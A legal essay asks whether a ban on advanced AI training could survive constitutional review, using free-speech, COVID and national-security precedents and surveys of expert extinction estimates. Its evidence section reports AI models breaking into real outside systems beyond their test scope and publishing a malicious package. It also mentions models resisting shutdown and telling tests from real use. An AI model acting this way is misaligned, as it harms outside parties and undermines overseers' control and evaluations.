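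This counts uncertainty in the government's favor, which is close to the opposite of the rule in *Brown*. But Roberts was not applying strict scrutiny. In religious liberty cases, a law usually triggers that test only if it treats worship worse than comparable secular activities, and he thought California had treated churches like concerts and lectures, where people also sit together for a long time. The church was also asking for an emergency order, which required its rights to be "indisputably clear". So the opinion gives weak support to a government that must pass strict scrutiny, even though its reasoning about expertise would apply very well to AI.

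By November, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts. New York was limiting attendance at worship to 10 people in its worst-affected "red" zones and 25 in the surrounding "orange" zones. The Catholic diocese of Brooklyn and an Orthodox Jewish organization challenged the caps, which the Supreme Court blocked by five votes to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020).

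The majority called slowing the spread of COVID-19, which had by then killed more than 250,000 Americans, "unquestionably" a compelling interest. But the caps were not narrowly tailored. They were much tighter than the rules in many other places that the virus had hit hard. They also did not vary with the size of the building, although most of the affected churches could seat at least 500 people and two could seat over 1,000. New York could have limited attendance to a percentage of capacity. "Essential" businesses in a red zone, including acupuncturists and campgrounds, could admit as many people as they liked.

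The majority also relied on the fact that the worshippers had followed the health rules and nobody had traced an outbreak to their services. AI companies would make the same argument, since no model has yet come close to causing human extinction, but it should count for less in their case. If the services had been spreading the virus, months of them would probably have produced an outbreak for officials to find. Human extinction can happen only once, so the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence that AI is safe.

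The dissenters thought the majority was second-guessing experts about a deadly disease. Justice Sotomayor cited medical testimony that the virus spreads most easily when many people talk and sing together indoors for an hour or more, which they do in church but not in a bicycle repair shop. New York had closed theaters and concert halls completely, so in her view it had treated worship better than comparable gatherings.

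Roberts dissented on the narrower ground that an order was unnecessary, because New York had already moved the plaintiffs' neighborhoods out of the restricted zones. He agreed that the caps seemed unduly restrictive. In February 2021, in the U.S. Supreme Court's second decision in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, he voted to lift California's complete ban on indoor worship in most of the state. He still deferred to the state's finding that singing spreads the virus, but he wrote that deference "has its limits" and did not accept the state's conclusion that no one could safely worship in even the largest cathedral.

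A total ban on advanced AI, like a total ban on indoor worship, makes no allowance for precautions, so the government would have to explain why even the most careful laboratory could not do the work safely. The claim that no precautions are enough is more plausible for superintelligence than for worship in an almost empty cathedral, but it needs evidence.

Courts also gave states less leeway as the pandemic went on. Justice Gorsuch wrote in the Brooklyn case that Roberts's reasons for deference had expired. In the second *South Bay* case, he complained that officials kept "moving the goalposts" and that it was too late to defend extreme measures as temporary. A pause on AI training would probably get the most deference in its first months. If Congress promised to end the pause once a new department had written its rules, and the rules never came, judges would defer less.

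The pandemic rulings were also quick and provisional. In the Brooklyn case, the justices acted 13 days after the diocese applied, while its appeal was still pending, and treated even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as an irreparable injury. An AI company could ask for a similar order suspending a ban during its lawsuit. The government would answer that even a temporary order could do permanent damage, because the company might use the time to train the system Congress wanted to prevent. Judges consider the public interest before issuing such orders, so this argument might persuade a court to keep the ban in force during the lawsuit, even if it doubted the government's case.

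### How *Tandon* treats exemptions

California limited gatherings in private homes to three households. A group that wanted to hold religious meetings at home sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the rule as applied to them in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), again by five votes to four. The majority objected that hair salons, shops, cinemas and indoor restaurants could bring together more than three households at a time.

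Under the ruling, a court judges exemptions by comparing the risks that the restricted and permitted activities pose to the government's stated interest, and it ignores why people engage in them. If the state lets other activities continue with precautions, it must show that the restricted activity would be more dangerous even with the same precautions. Otherwise, it must allow that activity on the same terms.

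Justice Elena Kagan, joined in dissent by Breyer and Sotomayor, rejected the comparison and accused the majority of requiring the state to treat "apples and watermelons" alike. California had limited secular gatherings at home in the same way. Its experts had testified, without contradiction, that homes are riskier than shops because they are smaller and less ventilated, visitors talk for longer, and people are less likely to wear masks.

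These cases concern religion, where exemptions can trigger strict scrutiny as well as help a law fail it. But judges assess a law's fit with its goal in much the same way in speech cases. In *Brown*, Scalia cited a religious liberty decision to explain why California's law was both underinclusive and overinclusive. Gorsuch made the same criticism of California's worship rules, citing a decision about corporate political speech.

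### Which failure an AI ban would resemble

If a court doubts the evidence of extinction risk, an AI ban looks like the law in *Brown*. The government would have forecasts, disputed expert opinion and perhaps laboratory tests in which models misbehaved. Predicting human extinction from those tests is much more speculative than predicting a schoolyard fight from a loud noise. A judge who followed Scalia would find no actual problem, and the ban would fail before the court considered its thresholds or exemptions.

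However, a government restricting AI would avoid one of California's difficulties. The state's expert had found the same effects in cartoons, which made it hard to explain why games were special. No comparable everyday product has been accused of threatening human survival, so if a government could prove the danger at all, it could more easily show that advanced AI was the source.

If the court accepts the evidence, an AI ban looks more like the worship limits. The companies would stop disputing the danger and argue instead that the ban restricts more than necessary. They would propose safety tests, inspections and secure facilities, as the churches had proposed masks, distancing and percentage limits. Under *Tandon*, the government must show that such measures would not be enough. The justices also faulted New York for having stricter caps than other places, so a US ban might look excessive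 if every other country only required licenses. An international agreement would help the government answer that objection.

The government could probably answer this second argument more easily than the states did. New York knew how the virus spread and which precautions reduced the risk, so judges could ask why it had not used those instead of limiting worship. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, there may be no comparable precaution. But the government would also have to prove that none exists, and any exemption in the law would make that harder to prove.

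Congress would be most tempted to exempt the military and intelligence agencies, because it might not want to give up a weapon that China could build. Under *Tandon*, though, only a system's risk matters, not the reason for building it. If the Pentagon could train a model above the legal limit in a guarded facility, a company would ask to do the same with equal security. The government would then have to show that the company's model would be more dangerous.

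Whether the government could justify exempting the military depends on which danger the ban is meant to prevent. If Congress fears that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, an exemption makes sense, because soldiers are less likely to misuse the model and can keep it secret. For much the same reason, the government keeps nuclear weapons but bars citizens from owning them. But if Congress fears that the system will escape human control, it matters much less who built it. The government would probably call MIRI's researchers as witnesses, and they think catastrophe is likely if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The company's lawyers would ask them whether that includes the military.

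The government could reasonably reply that one closely watched project is safer than ten competing ones, even if each is equally dangerous. It could also cite Roberts's opinion in *Williams-Yulee*, where he accepted gaps in a speech restriction. But a judge could see the exemption as a sign that officials did not believe their own forecast. The judge in the Anthropic case drew a similar inference when the Pentagon kept negotiating with a company it had called a security risk.

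A law could, however, exempt less dangerous systems. In *Holder*, Roberts gave Congress credit for leaving medicine and religious materials out of its ban, and *Tandon* does not require a state to restrict activities that pose little risk. For example, a law could permit a model that only reads X-rays or steers a missile, whether a hospital or the Air Force owns it. But if either owner wanted to build a more general system, the same rule would have to apply to both.

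## Dennis v. United States: weighing a grave harm against a low probability

In *Brown*, doubt about the harm counted against California. A government defending an AI ban might reply that this rule suits a case about children's video games but not one about human extinction, because even a small chance of so large a harm is worth preventing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of the leaders of the American Communist Party although nobody had shown that a revolution was close.

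### Judge Hand's formula

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, or to organize a group that advocated it. In 1948 prosecutors charged eleven Communist Party leaders with conspiring to do both. A jury convicted them after a nine-month trial, and all but one received five years in prison.

The convictions were hard to reconcile with a test that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had announced in 1919, which allowed the government to punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger" of some harm that Congress had the power to prevent. The party leaders had recruited members and taught Marxist doctrine. The jury found that they meant to revolt as soon as circumstances allowed, but a revolt might have been many years away.

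Judge Learned Hand heard their first appeal. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* quotes him asking how long a government that discovers such a conspiracy must wait before the danger becomes "present". He answered that a court should instead ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justifies the invasion of free speech needed to avoid the danger.

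Written as an inequality, the formula makes a restriction valid if P × G is greater than B, where P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and B is the burden on speech. Hand had used almost the same inequality in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a barge that had broken loose was negligent.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's wording in an opinion that three other justices joined. Two more voted to uphold the convictions for their own reasons and two dissented, so the formula never had a majority. Vinson wrote that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". Supporters of an AI ban similarly argue that the government need not wait until a dangerous system appears.

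But Vinson did not really use the formula he adopted. He refused to make the revolution's chance of success the test, because even a hopeless revolt does great damage. He treated the attempt itself as the evil, and he thought the party was organized to make one. That reasoning does not transfer to AI, because a failed attempt to build superintelligence would mostly waste money. The government would therefore have to put the probability of extinction itself into the formula.

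Vinson also showed how loosely a judge might estimate a probability. His evidence of danger included the "inflammable nature of world conditions" and uprisings in other countries. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" whom hardly anyone believed.

### Eight billion lives at three probabilities

About eight billion people are alive, so the formula produces very large numbers when the harm is extinction. Expected deaths equal the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability of extinction. The last column assumes that a ban would remove only a tenth of the risk.

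| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 800 |

The first figure for expected deaths is larger than the population of the United States, and the second is close to that of New York City. The probability in the last row is 50,000 times smaller than in the first, yet the expected deaths are more than twice the number of people killed on September 11, 2001. Counting future generations who would never be born would make every figure much larger.

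A court that accepted these numbers would have trouble striking down any restriction. Suppose a university course in machine learning raised the probability of extinction by one in a billion, because one of its students might someday make a disastrous discovery. The expected loss would be eight lives. Few people think the freedom to teach one course is worth eight lives, so the formula would let the government close the course and any other that posed a similar risk.

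The formula also weighs the danger only against the burden on speech, but an AI ban could cause deaths too. If it delayed a drug that would have saved 10,000 people, it would do more harm than good in the bottom row. When the probabilities are this small, each side can also invent a catastrophe that outweighs the other's. A company could claim that the ban itself made extinction slightly more likely, since advanced AI might have stopped a pandemic that nothing else could, and nobody can show that this chance is less than one in a million either.

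Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives the example of a stranger who asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to pay you $1 billion tomorrow. If you think there is more than one chance in a billion that he is honest, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. He can overcome any further doubt by promising more. If a government could justify censorship this way, it could overcome doubts about a disaster's probability by describing a worse disaster.

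### How *Yates* and *Brandenburg* retreated

The Supreme Court began to back away from *Dennis* within six years. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), it reversed the convictions of 14 lower-ranking Communist leaders in California. Justice John Marshall Harlan read the Smith Act to forbid urging people to do something, now or in the future, but not urging them merely to believe something. This reading made convictions much harder to obtain. But Harlan was interpreting the statute, so he did not have to decide whether Hand's formula correctly interpreted the First Amendment.

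The larger change came in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to film a rally, where he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

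Under *Brandenburg*, a prosecutor must prove intent, imminence and likelihood, and a graver harm does not make up for a missing element. The defendants in *Dennis* would almost certainly win today, because a revolution at some suitable future time is not imminent. But the justices never formally overruled *Dennis*, and they cited it in *Brandenburg* as if the two cases agreed.

*Brandenburg* would protect an engineer who said in a speech that people should someday defy an AI ban, but it does not settle whether the ban itself is valid. A company that trains a model or a scientist who publishes an algorithm is not urging anyone to break the law. The danger in the scientist's paper comes from what readers can do with the information, as in the 1979 dispute over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. In *Holder*, the Court likewise allowed Congress to punish the teaching of skills without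 proof of an imminent attack.

A government lawyer might therefore argue that *Dennis* still governs speech that *Brandenburg* does not cover, but this seems unlikely to work. Courts now apply strict scrutiny, not Hand's formula, to most content-based laws outside a few traditional exceptions. The reasons for protecting advocacy also apply to research. Healy (2009) argues that even speech urging crime serves the search for truth, self-government and self-fulfillment, and a scientific paper has a better claim to serve the search for truth than a Klan speech does.

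Still, the justices wrote *Brandenburg* with crowds and agitators in mind. *Terrorist Speech and the Future of Free Expression*, a law article, notes that a person with $1,000, a laboratory and a basic knowledge of microbiology can now do far more damage than an average person could in 1776 or 1976. It finds that neither American nor British law has adequately addressed what this means for free speech. If a few readers can do irreparable harm, a government that waits until the danger is imminent may act too late.

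### Posner's case for giving up some liberty

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, made the fullest argument for weighing liberty against catastrophe. In *Security Versus Civil Liberties* (2001), written after the September 11 attacks, he argued that neither safety nor liberty has priority. He thought judges had always defined constitutional rights by balancing the two, so rights should shrink when the danger grows. He also thought officials had underestimated threats, as they did before Pearl Harbor and September 11, more often than they had exaggerated them.

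Posner extended the argument to human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of the book, Stone (2005) reports one proposal that resembles a publication ban. Australian biologists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a lethal virus, and they later published their method. Posner feared that this gave terrorists a blueprint, and he wanted an international agency to regulate the publication of research on such pathogens. He also considered the extent of civil liberties historically unprecedented and thought there must be room to curtail them without causing a political disaster.

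Posner did not press the same case for AI. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), he put superintelligent machines among the dangers that would need decades of scientific progress to become real. But the argument depends on a threat's size and likelihood, not its source, so someone who now takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously could use it.

The risk of extinction also gives Posner an answer to one of his opponents. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against a law that allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without a hearing. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came from laws like this one, not from terrorism. Posner's *The Religion of Civil Liberties* (2004) called this attitude dogma. Yet Hoffmann reasoned that Britain would certainly survive al-Qaeda, whereas its survival against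 Hitler had "hung in the balance". He also accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland had justified harsh laws. A real threat to kill everyone would be much more like the dangers he thought could justify emergency powers.

Outside free speech law, judges have sometimes refused to take even small chances with people's lives. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on whether a court could stop a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, describes a 1946 dispute between a railroad and a coal company in Kentucky. The company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and the railroad's tracks might have been hit by a landslide as a result. The trial judge refused to stop the work because he thought a slide was too unlikely to hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

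That sentence goes further than Hand's formula because it drops the discount for improbability. Taken literally, it would also require stopping the trains, since every railroad eventually causes a death. The court was protecting an identifiable group of passengers from a physical process that the experts understood, and nobody claimed a constitutional right to remove the pillars.

### *Korematsu* and the danger of frightened judges

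Posner's critics answer that the courts have made some of their worst mistakes when they deferred to frightened officials. Their usual example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, refused to leave his home in California when the Army excluded people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that restrictions on a racial group deserve "the most rigid scrutiny", an early form of strict scrutiny, but he accepted the Army's judgment that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

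John DeWitt, the general who recommended the exclusion, had almost no evidence of sabotage. He argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a disturbing sign that it would come. Government lawyers knew that intelligence reports contradicted some of his claims and did not tell the justices. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction for that reason. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2018 that the Supreme Court's decision upholding the conviction had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

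Posner had defended the Army's choice in 2001. He conceded that internment did not shorten the war, but argued that nobody could have known that in advance, so the Army was right to err on the side of caution. This overlooks what some officials did know. *Truth about Our Institutions* (2002), a reply to a later Posner essay, objects that officials cover up their mistakes and that the burden of lost liberty falls unevenly. Both happened in the internment of Japanese Americans. Posner's list of underestimated threats also supports his argument less than it seems to, because it is hard to see how censorship would have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor or most of the other disasters on the list.

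The comparison between *Korematsu* and an AI ban has limits. The ban would not imprison people for their ancestry, and AI companies can afford excellent lawyers. The Army also did not simply make an honest mistake in calculating the risk. *Korematsu* is therefore better evidence against courts deferring blindly to the government than against courts weighing risks.

The internment of Japanese Americans most closely parallels AI in General DeWitt's reasoning that the absence of sabotage indicated that sabotage would come. Officials made a milder version of this argument about TikTok, and they could make a similar one about AI by treating a model's good behavior as a sign of deception. A court should then want independent evidence of deception, such as tests in which similar models deceived their developers.

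### Would a minimum probability help?

One way to repair the formula is to ignore any danger below a fixed probability, however terrible it is. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court already does something like this when free speech conflicts with national security, although lower courts and scholars had usually assumed that judges should weigh costs and benefits. He approves because the government usually knows more about the threat than the speaker does, which gives it an advantage in court, and because judges, like other people, tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid but very unlikely.

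*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes cutoffs of this kind as widespread in American risk regulation. A cutoff would dispose of the university course example and the company's far-fetched claim that a ban might cause extinction. If judges set it at 1%, the government could rely on a 5% risk of extinction but not a 0.1% risk.

That result is uncomfortable, because a 0.1% risk of extinction still means eight million expected deaths. The cutoff would also give full weight to a 1.1% chance of killing a thousand people but none to a 0.9% chance of killing everyone.

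Judges would also have to decide which probability to measure. A 5% risk from the whole industry might come from a thousand training runs that each add about 0.005%. If every developer could defeat the ban by pointing to its own small share, the total risk would remain. A court could avoid this by measuring the combined risk of all the activity the law covers. But then the law might restrict a harmless project because of what other companies do, which is a problem for narrow tailoring.

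The most serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to say which side of the line a risk falls on. Posner's best-known calculation concerned a particle collider on Long Island, which some people feared could turn the Earth into a small ball of "strange matter". As Stone recounts it, the collider cost $1.7 billion and offered benefits worth $2.1 billion. Posner then supposed, for the sake of argument, that it had a one in ten million chance each year of ending the human race, a loss he valued at $600 trillion. The expected loss was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting. That raised the total cost to $2.2 billion, more than the benefits, so on these figures the collider should close.

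If the risk were half as large, the same calculation would favor keeping the collider open, and the real uncertainty was far greater than a factor of two. Parson reports that two teams of physicists calculated upper limits on the annual risk ranging from one in 50,000 to one in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. With Posner's dollar value for humanity, those limits imply expected losses from $12 billion a year down to $1,200 a year. Parson concludes that Posner did little to develop his method and applied it inconsistently.

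Very low estimates are also vulnerable to errors in reasoning, as *Probing the Improbable* (2010) sets out formally. An expert's calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk if it is flawed. Suppose an AI company's expert puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning is wrong and, if it is, a one in a thousand risk of extinction. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times his estimate. A judge should therefore distrust the expert's figure, but she would have learned very little about the true risk, because the new total depends on two more guesses.

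Posner himself sometimes argued without numbers. *Posner forgets himself again* (2005), a blog post about his views on surveillance, quotes him as saying that nobody can quantify the risk of terrorism and concluding "Better safe than sorry". The economist John Quiggin commented that this was just the precautionary principle, which Posner had shown no sympathy for before. Posner's reasoning also removes the discount for improbability that was supposed to limit Hand's formula.

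### Would a demand for specific evidence help?

A court could refuse to consider the gravity of a harm until the government offers specific evidence of how that harm would happen, instead of setting a minimum probability. Breyer asked for this evidence in *Holder*, and the "actual problem" requirement in *Brown* has much the same effect. To defend an AI ban under this approach, the government would have to support each step of its forecast separately.

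Generalist judges are better at evaluating the evidence for a risk than at deciding whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. They can ask whether an experiment measured what its designers say it did, whether other researchers repeated it, and who paid for it. As Johnson argued in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), courts can use such qualitative reasoning to evaluate catastrophic risks from science even when the probabilities are unreliable.

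Johnson's main example is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. It stopped relying on that argument after a leading theorist questioned it, and published a new one in 2008. A judge could notice without knowing any physics that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons kept changing, and that about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, which makes disinterested experts hard to find. AI poses a similar problem, since many of those who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, and some of the best-known critics have spent their careers warning about the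 danger.

No court has tested this approach on a threat to the whole planet. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider for lack of jurisdiction, so she never ruled on whether it was safe (ABA Journal, *Judge Tosses Doomsday Lawsuit for Lack of Jurisdiction*).

Requiring evidence would rule out the most fanciful uses of Hand's formula, but it could also prevent the government from acting in time. In 1892 a New York judge refused to stop a neighbor's blasting and told the plaintiff to come back if he gathered better evidence of danger. That approach is sensible when the worst outcome is a damaged house, but it doesn't work if the only evidence that would satisfy a court is human extinction itself, because no one would survive to bring the case again.

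The size of the harm might reasonably affect how much proof a judge demands at each step, even if it cannot replace proof altogether. She could accept good laboratory evidence that models resist shutdown, for instance, without requiring a case in which one had escaped and killed people. This would keep the sensible part of Hand's idea, that people take more care when more is at stake. But Scalia's opinion in *Brown* makes no such allowance for graver harms, and a lower court that made one would have to explain why ambiguous proof should count for more when the predicted harm is greater.

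## Whether the evidence on AI and human extinction shows a compelling interest

Companies are unlikely to dispute in court that human survival is important. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court thought it "obvious and unarguable" that no government interest is more compelling than the nation's security, and preventing the death of everyone in the nation must be at least as weighty. The government would therefore quickly establish that its interest is compelling in the abstract. It would then have to show that an actual problem exists, which would take up most of the trial.

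The two sides would disagree about whether the problem is extinction itself or the risk of it. The government could not show that AI will probably kill everyone, since many of the experts who worry about extinction put the chance well below half. But it could argue that the risk is itself a problem and already exists. It would then need to show only that a substantial risk of extinction more likely than not exists, which is the usual standard of proof in civil cases. *Holder* and the D.C. Circuit's TikTok ruling both accepted a risk as enough, while *Brown* required proof that the restricted speech causes the harm. The challengers would rely on *Brown* and argue that fear of a risk nobody can measure is not enough.

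### What AI systems have already done

The government's best evidence would be the security incidents of 2026, because they are actual events rather than forecasts. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

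Other companies have had similar trouble. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July and that AI agents have also hacked government websites.

These incidents prove that an AI system can attack real targets that nobody meant it to attack, and that a leading developer can fail to contain it. In 2024, a lawyer could have supported those claims only with laboratory tests. But the incidents look more like accidents than deliberate defiance by the AI. The challengers would point out that the Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises, that they were online because of human error, and that Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

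The government would also show that AI is improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long the software tasks that a model can complete half the time would take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. This would help the government explain why it can't wait for a more dangerous model before it acts. However, METR measures competence, mostly at software, so its figures don't show whether a more capable system would harm anyone.

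Both sides would cite the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, before the summer's break-ins. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, which would help the challengers. But it added that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that tests might miss dangerous abilities because models had become better at telling a test from real use.

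The incidents are good evidence for the start of the chain of events that extinction would require, but almost no evidence for the end. After a break-in, a far more capable system would still have to pursue aims its makers did not intend, escape their control and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Every human being would then have to die, which is a much stronger claim than that a disaster would kill many people.

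The government could avoid the later steps by defining the problem as AI systems that break into computers. It could easily prove that this problem exists. But a court would then ask why laws on computer crime, or rules for running tests safely, were not enough. Dangers that are easier to prove are less likely to justify a complete ban on building advanced AI.

### Warnings from inside the companies

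Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, at Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The colleague, Jacob Coxon, had warned that the industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

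Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

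Such statements would be unusually useful in court if the speaker's employer were suing to overturn the ban. Federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. But a party cannot use that rule to keep out its own statements, or statements its employees made about matters within their jobs while it employed them. Hubinger's job is to study whether AI is safe, so the government could probably use his estimate against Anthropic. Anthropic would reply that he gave a personal view. A researcher who spoke only after leaving would have to testify in person.

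The warnings are also more credible because they come from people who stand to gain from AI's success. Skeptics answer that companies can benefit from such warnings, because calling a product dangerous advertises its power and strict rules would hurt smaller rivals most. Those motives may explain some executives' speeches, but they don't explain why a researcher would resign.

The warnings are weaker than the headlines suggest. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported that Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade and that he considered current models low-risk. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it, but it does not mention extinction. It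 asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and a challenger would say that the signatories have not endorsed a ban.

This affects who should bring the case. If Anthropic or OpenAI sued, its lawyers would have to argue that their client's own safety researchers were wrong. A university laboratory or small developer whose staff had never made such statements would be a much better plaintiff.

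### What the surveys and forecasts measured

The government would want to show that concern extends beyond a few companies. The most frequently cited survey dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

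Newer estimates come mostly from individuals, not from large samples. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two of the highest, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table below lists several estimates and what each person or group was predicting. The rows dated 2022 and 2023 are included for historical context.

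| Source of the estimate | Predicted event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament (2022) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament (2022) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (2023) | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
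| Evan Hubinger (2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, with no period stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams (2026) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

A lawyer for the challengers would start with the middle column. Amodei was describing a catastrophe for civilization, which people might survive, and the 2023 survey combined extinction with disempowerment. Lists that put the numbers side by side have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, includes Christiano's 46% among estimates that run up to 99.9%, though it cautions that people define "doom" differently. Christiano's figure comes from a 2023 post, where it was the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.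 He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%.

The challengers would then question the method. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation speculates that such surveys attract junior people and those who are keen to have their voices heard, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts also asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, double the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely.

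AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. The project has repeated the survey several times, and a 15% response rate doesn't prove bias in either direction. But self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience nearly the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this answer and the survey's partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

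The 2022 tournament in the table included superforecasters, whose record of unusually accurate predictions about world events might make them seem more reliable. They put the risk at about an eighth of the AI experts' figure, even after the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. The challengers would want a superforecaster to testify. On cross-examination, the government would point out that the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did it in July 2025. The AI experts did not do much better, giving it an 8.6% chance.

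An opposing lawyer could also challenge forecasts over how the questions were worded. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a regular panel of AI experts. It first reported that the experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But critics noticed that it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, which is a different quantity. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

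Other recent surveys help each side less than they appear to:

- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development. That is a view about policy, and a researcher could hold it because of unemployment or cyberattacks.
- A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers suggest that they are not concerned about extinction. But someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might still name disinformation as the greatest worry.
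- In a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 61% thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. These are the kind of experts whom judges trusted in *Holder*. However, a catastrophe need not be an extinction, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the project.

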